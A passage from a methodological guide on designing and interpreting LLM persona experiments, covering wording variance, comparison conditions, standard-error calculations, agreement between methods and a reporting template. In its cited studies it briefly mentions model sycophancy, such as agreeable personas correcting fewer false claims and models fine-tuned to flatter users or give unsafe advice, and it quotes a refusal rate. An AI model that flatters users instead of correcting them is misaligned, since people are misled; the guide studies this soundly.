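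The experiment also needs to test several random vectors and at least one vector for a similar trait, all at the same strength. Suppose subtracting an agreeableness vector raises corrections by 14 points, a cheerfulness vector by 11 and the random ones by 1 on average. Most of the effect would then be due to pleasantness in general. Persona prompts need comparisons too, such as a punctual persona or a name alone. In one of Bose's tasks, gpt-oss refused 23.8% of requests without a persona but only about 2% with either the agreeable or the disagreeable one. Comparing just one of these personas with no persona would have made the drop look like an effect of that persona's trait, although it occurred with both.

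## Deciding what a persona experiment has shown

The researcher in the Sydney experiment could draw four conclusions from her 18-point gap, each stronger than the one before:

| Claim | In the Sydney experiment | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This text changed the outcome | Swapping one prompt for the other lowers corrections | The same messages for both versions, enough replies and reliable scoring |
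| The persona as a whole changed it | Kind, warm characters correct fewer errors than cold, harsh ones, however she describes them | Many wordings of each persona, and a neutral persona for comparison |
| The trait changed it | Agreeableness lowers corrections | Checks on the target trait and on everything else, no overlap between prompt and outcome, and agreement between methods |
| The trait would do so elsewhere | Agreeable models correct fewer errors in general, or in a real product | Tests on models and settings that played no part in designing the experiment |

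With one prompt per pole and 500 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 13 to 23 points. That supports the claim about the text, which is enough for a company choosing between these two prompts. The interval doesn't show whether other descriptions of a kind assistant would have the same effect, or which part of the description matters.

A broad study can still fail to establish a claim about a trait. Shah and colleagues tested many personas and models, so the link they found between agreeableness and sycophancy doesn't depend on a single description or model. But their personas differed in more than agreeableness, so the results support a claim about agreeable characters in most of those models, and only a tentative claim about agreeableness itself.

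### Why more replies to the same prompt don't help

One pair of prompts is a sample of one from all the ways to describe a kind assistant and an unkind one. To make a claim about the persona, the researcher has to treat wording as a random factor, meaning that her wordings stand for a larger set she might have used. If she uses V wordings per pole and collects n replies per pole, the standard error of the gap is:

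√[2 × (σ_w² / V + σ_r² / n)]

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the correction rate between wordings of the same persona, and σ_r is the standard deviation of individual replies. Suppose σ_w is 4 percentage points and σ_r is 40, which is what a yes-or-no outcome has when the rate is 80%. With 10,000 replies per pole:

One wording: √[2 × (16 / 1 + 1,600 / 10,000)] = √32.32 ≈ 5.7

Twenty wordings: √[2 × (16 / 20 + 1,600 / 10,000)] = √1.92 ≈ 1.4

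Using twenty wordings with 50 replies each would reduce the standard error from 5.7 to 2.2 with a tenth of the original data, whereas collecting a million replies to one wording would leave it at 5.7.

A researcher who ignores variation between wordings would calculate a standard error of 0.57 from her 10,000 replies. Her one pair of prompts would then produce a "significant" gap about 85% of the time, even if agreeableness had no effect. She couldn't discover the problem from her own data because, with one wording per pole, she can't measure how much results vary between wordings.

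The formula simplifies one from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which adapts a theory that Cronbach and others developed for psychological tests. The full version also has terms for the test items, the judges and their interactions with the wording. Messing used LLM judges to compare pairs of chatbot replies, and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of these intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings. The percentage was higher with 100 comparisons, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval around the result from a single judge and wording.

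#### Choosing the wordings

The wordings have to describe the same persona without changing the task. One of Messing's tests used multiple-choice questions, and one prompt variant omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it ran on until they were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the variant because it had changed the answer format. In the Sydney experiment, a prompt that adds "avoids contradicting people" is likewise a different manipulation, and the researcher should exclude it before she sees its results.

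Twenty paraphrases that one model writes in one go may be too similar to reveal much, so it is better to have several people independently write descriptions from the same definition of agreeableness. In a small pilot, the researcher can estimate σ_w by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the wordings' correction rates, then taking the square root. If each wording gets 400 replies and the correction rates have a variance of 20, chance accounts for 1,600 / 400 = 4 of it. The remaining variance is 16, so the estimate of σ_w is 4 points.

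A researcher who tries several wordings of each persona prompt has to report the results for all of them. Suppose she tries ten agreeable prompts and ten disagreeable ones, then reports only the agreeable prompt with the fewest corrections and the disagreeable one with the most. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. If the standard deviation between wordings is 4 points, she should expect a gap of 2 × 1.54 × 4 ≈ 12 points even if agreeableness has no effect.

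### How much wording, format and setting matter

Prompt wording matters much more in some tasks than in others. When Messing had LLM judges rate the safety of replies, the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, and the choice of judge for 43.8%. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to chance variation within a model. For fluency, the prompt's share was 4%. None of these figures comes from persona prompts, so they can't predict how much a persona's wording will matter, but the differences between tasks are a reason to test it in a pilot.

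The tone of a persona prompt alone can change a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, told 12 models to respond as a human being to ten survey questions about values. They wrote the instruction in 30 ways, varying its tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and its description of the person. They placed the answers on a map that researchers use to compare countries' values. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B's position by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B's by no more than 0.11.

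Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise from wording and random sampling with the differences between models, and found that the noise was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This noise is for a single answer, so an average over all 30 wordings would be more precise. They stress that a stable answer may still measure the wrong thing, and the same applies to a persona effect that persists across twenty wordings.

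How a prompt conveys an attribute can matter more than the prompt's exact words. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models six kinds of cue to a user's age, gender or ethnicity, including a name, an explicit statement and a past conversation. They collected 10.5 million replies to requests for advice and writing. The results from different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but differences between groups of users were significant in only 1 of 24 comparisons when the cue was a name in the system prompt, and in 20 of 24 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message.

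The correlations were high, probably because the models answered some questions differently from others regardless of the cue. A study of bias depends on the much smaller differences between groups. On two of the tasks, the difference between Black and White users went in opposite directions depending on whether the cue was a conversation history or an explicit statement. Weeber and colleagues therefore advise against basing claims on a single cue.

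Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reached a similar conclusion about models that play a member of a demographic group. They identified nine prompt formats in 47 earlier papers and tested them on five models. The models produced fewer stereotypes, and survey answers closer to real people's, when the prompt presented the persona as an interview or used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman". Two studies of how well models represent Hispanic women could therefore produce different results because one used names and the other used labels.

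#### The same prompt in different settings

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents identical personality prompts in four kinds of conversation. In one, the agent argued with a seller over a refund, and in another it decided with a partner which artworks to save from a fire. These are the shares of conversations that ended in agreement:

| Trait in the prompt | Refund, high | Refund, low | Artworks, high | Artworks, low |
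|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |

Agreeableness raised agreement by 20 points in both settings, whereas extraversion raised it by 40 points in one and lowered it by 10 in the other. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten conversations, and a 10-point difference could come from a single conversation. The agreeable prompt included the word "cooperative" and the disagreeable prompt included "argumentative", and these words come close to naming the outcome.

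The three researchers interpret the variation between settings through Whole Trait Theory, which describes a trait as a person's distribution of momentary states. An extravert can be quiet in a negotiation and still be an extravert on average. This interpretation is reasonable, but almost any pattern fits the theory after the fact. A researcher who expects agreeableness to show in small talk but not in disputes should say so before the experiment. Without such a prediction, she should treat a result that changes with the setting as evidence only about the setting in which she measured it.

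### When prompts, vectors and fine-tuning disagree

The strongest evidence for a claim about a trait is that different methods of inducing it give similar results, because prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning have different side effects. If all three lead the model to make fewer corrections, and the drop for each added point of agreeableness is similar, side effects are unlikely to explain the drop.

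However, the three methods are less independent than they seem. Researchers often compute vectors from prompted replies and use a prompted model to write the fine-tuning examples, so one poor description of agreeableness can distort all three. It is safer to start each method from a different description, or to fine-tune on conversations that people wrote.

Agreement also doesn't rule out a broader cause. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards either joy or anger made it less likely to correct false information in a question. Almost any emotional steering might therefore reduce corrections in the Sydney experiment, so the researcher still needs comparison vectors.

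Some evidence suggests that prompting and fine-tuning can have similar effects inside a model. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer between the activations of a prompted model and a fine-tuned one as they answered the same personality questionnaire. But processing the same questions makes their activations similar anyway, and the comparison doesn't show that the models would behave alike.

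A persona can behave quite differently when it is prompted than when it is steered. *Persona Non Grata* (April 2026), which compares the two methods, reports that personas ranked differently on safety tests depending on the method. In one model, a prosocial persona's position in the ranking reversed. A safety result for a prompted persona is therefore weak evidence about the steered version.

#### A failed manipulation or two constructs?

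Some disagreements come from the choice of measure. Banayeeanzade and colleagues induced emotions in Llama and counted how often its output matched the intended one. In open-ended writing, the output matched 75% of the time with simple prompts and 74% with fine-tuning. When the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, its choice matched every time with prompts but only 47% of the time with fine-tuning. A researcher who used only the list would conclude that fine-tuning had failed, but a prompted model can pick the right emotion by repeating its instructions.

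Other disagreements are harder to resolve. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested two ways of getting the advice a model would give in another language, such as Korean. They either told the model to answer in English as a native Korean speaker, or asked the question in Korean and translated the answer. Across 12 languages and eight models, the persona answers recommended confronting the other person in 32.3% of cases, compared with 28.8% for the translated answers and 34.1% for answers to the original English questions.

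The persona had effects of its own, such as a more positive tone and less concrete advice, and most of these kept their direction when Won and Hu reworded the persona. It therefore seems more likely to measure a second construct than to be a weak manipulation that leaves the model close to its English answers. That construct is roughly the model's idea of a Korean speaker, as opposed to its behaviour in Korean. Won and Hu didn't compare the results of either the persona or Korean prompts with advice from real Korean speakers, so neither method can serve as the standard for judging the other.

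In the Sydney experiment, the researcher should first check whether each method changed agreeable behaviour. If the vector didn't make the model more forgiving or more willing to share, the manipulation failed, and its lack of effect on corrections isn't evidence against the hypothesis. If both methods pass, she should compare their effects on separate parts of the trait. Suppose the prompt raises sympathy by 1.5 points and deference by 0.3, while fine-tuning raises sympathy by 0.3 and deference by 1.5. Both raise average agreeableness by 0.9. If only the fine-tuned model corrects fewer errors, deference is the more likely cause, and "agreeableness" is too broad a name for what she found.

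Frising and Balcells suspect a problem of this kind in their own steering vectors. Each Big Five trait combines such varied questionnaire items that a vector built from all of them may represent only an average personality. Until a researcher explains a disagreement, she should name the method in her conclusion, as in "prompted agreeableness lowers corrections".

### Other models and real use

A claim about other models needs a test on models that the researcher didn't use to develop the manipulation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to be sycophantic or to give unsafe advice on one subject, then measured the same behaviour on others. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed a line of this form:

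Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions would do so on about 54% of DIY questions. For sycophancy, the rates in the two domains were nearly equal, so a model that flattered users on 70% of legal questions did so on roughly 70% of sports questions.

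The researchers then predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four. The median R², the share of variation the predictions explained, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In one exception, when they trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 in OLMo 3 7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other models.

How far a trait spreads also depends on how the researcher induces it. Models trained only in their last few layers learned to give unsafe advice on the training subject, but the behaviour spread less to other subjects. Steering didn't show the same pattern across layers. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore offer good evidence that sycophancy induced by fine-tuning carries over between subjects and between models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They didn't test larger models or real products, where long system prompts and longer conversations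 could change the result.

### What published studies leave unspecified

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies published at leading AI conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population". About 65% didn't explicitly discuss whether their personas were representative, and 60% used wholly artificial interactions, such as pasting survey answers into a prompt as a description of a person. Most studies linked to some code or data, but some repositories contained only a few example personas.

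Most of the studies simulated users, so representativeness matters more to them than to an experiment on an agreeable assistant. But the omissions affect any claim about real use, since a reader can't tell where a result applies without knowing which people and tasks the study concerns.

Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist covering the application, population, data source, realism, reproducibility and generalisability of a study. It doesn't ask whether the manipulation changed what it was supposed to change. The following template adds this, with invented entries for the Sydney experiment:

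| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Text, persona, trait or wider, with the models and settings it covers | The agreeable persona lowers corrections in one model, in single-turn travel requests |
| Manipulation | Every wording tried, or the vector or training data, and its strength | 20 wordings per pole by four writers, none dropped |
| Comparisons | Neutral and irrelevant personas | A neutral prompt of equal length and a punctual persona |
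| Target trait | Change in conduct, for each condition, at the turn where the outcome occurs | Agreeable choices: 75% against 55% |
| Off-target changes | The limit set in advance and the result for each attribute | Geography passed, conscientiousness failed |
| Style | Length, certainty, formatting and refusals in each condition | 140 words against 60, with 1% refusals in both |
| Overlap | Phrases that name or suggest the outcome | None after replacing "harsh" |
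| Scoring | The judge, its instructions and agreement with people | Blind extraction of the capital, with 200 replies checked by hand |
| Precision | Numbers of wordings, messages and replies, and an interval that includes wording | Gap of 12 points (95% interval 9 to 15) |
| Exclusions | Replies, conditions or models left out, and why | None |
| Other methods and models | Results, or "not tested" | A vector lowered corrections by 10 points, other models not tested |
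| Materials | Model version, dates, settings, prompts, replies and code | All public |

In this example, the check on conscientiousness failed, so the claim can only be about the persona, even though two methods agreed. A researcher who fills in everything in the template except the results before collecting data will also have written most of a preregistration.

### Reading a null result

A null result counts against the hypothesis only if the experiment could have detected an effect. Suppose the two versions' correction rates differ by one point. With a standard error of 1.4, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 4 points, which rules out any large effect of these personas. With one wording per pole and a standard error of 5.7, the interval runs from about −10 to 12 points, so there could still be a large effect in either direction.

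If the interval is narrow, the researcher next looks at the check on conduct. If she compared only a "kind" persona with no persona, the trait may hardly have changed, and she needs a disagreeable version. The outcome also needs room to change. If both versions correct 99% of errors because the errors are obvious, such as a wrong capital for Australia, she needs harder ones. Finally, a side effect such as greater conscientiousness can hide the trait's effect.

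If none of these explanations fits, she can conclude that this range of agreeableness has little effect on corrections in this model. This finding is useful, and she should report it in as much detail as a positive one.

### Reading a study that lacks checks

A study that uses one prompt for each pole of a trait and runs no validation checks usually supports a claim only about the specific prompts it used. Its conclusion about the trait may still be right, and readers can often learn more from the published materials.

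The prompt is the place to start, because it shows whether the researchers asked the model for the outcome. If they published the replies, a reader can count the words and refusals in each condition in a few minutes. A reader with access to the model can also try the two prompts on a few choices about sharing or forgiving, and rerun the main test with five new wordings of each prompt. Other researchers can run a control that the original study left out, as happened in the dispute over warmth.

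Without any of this, a reader can still calculate how much wordings would have to vary to make the result unconvincing. With one wording per pole and many replies, the gap has to exceed about 2.8σ_w to be statistically significant when wording is treated as a random effect, where σ_w is the standard deviation across wordings. A gap of 18 points is significant if σ_w is below about 6.5 points, while a gap of 6 points is significant only if σ_w is below about 2.2. If other studies of the same model and task report more variation between paraphrases than that, the reader should wait for a replication with more wordings before believing the smaller effect.
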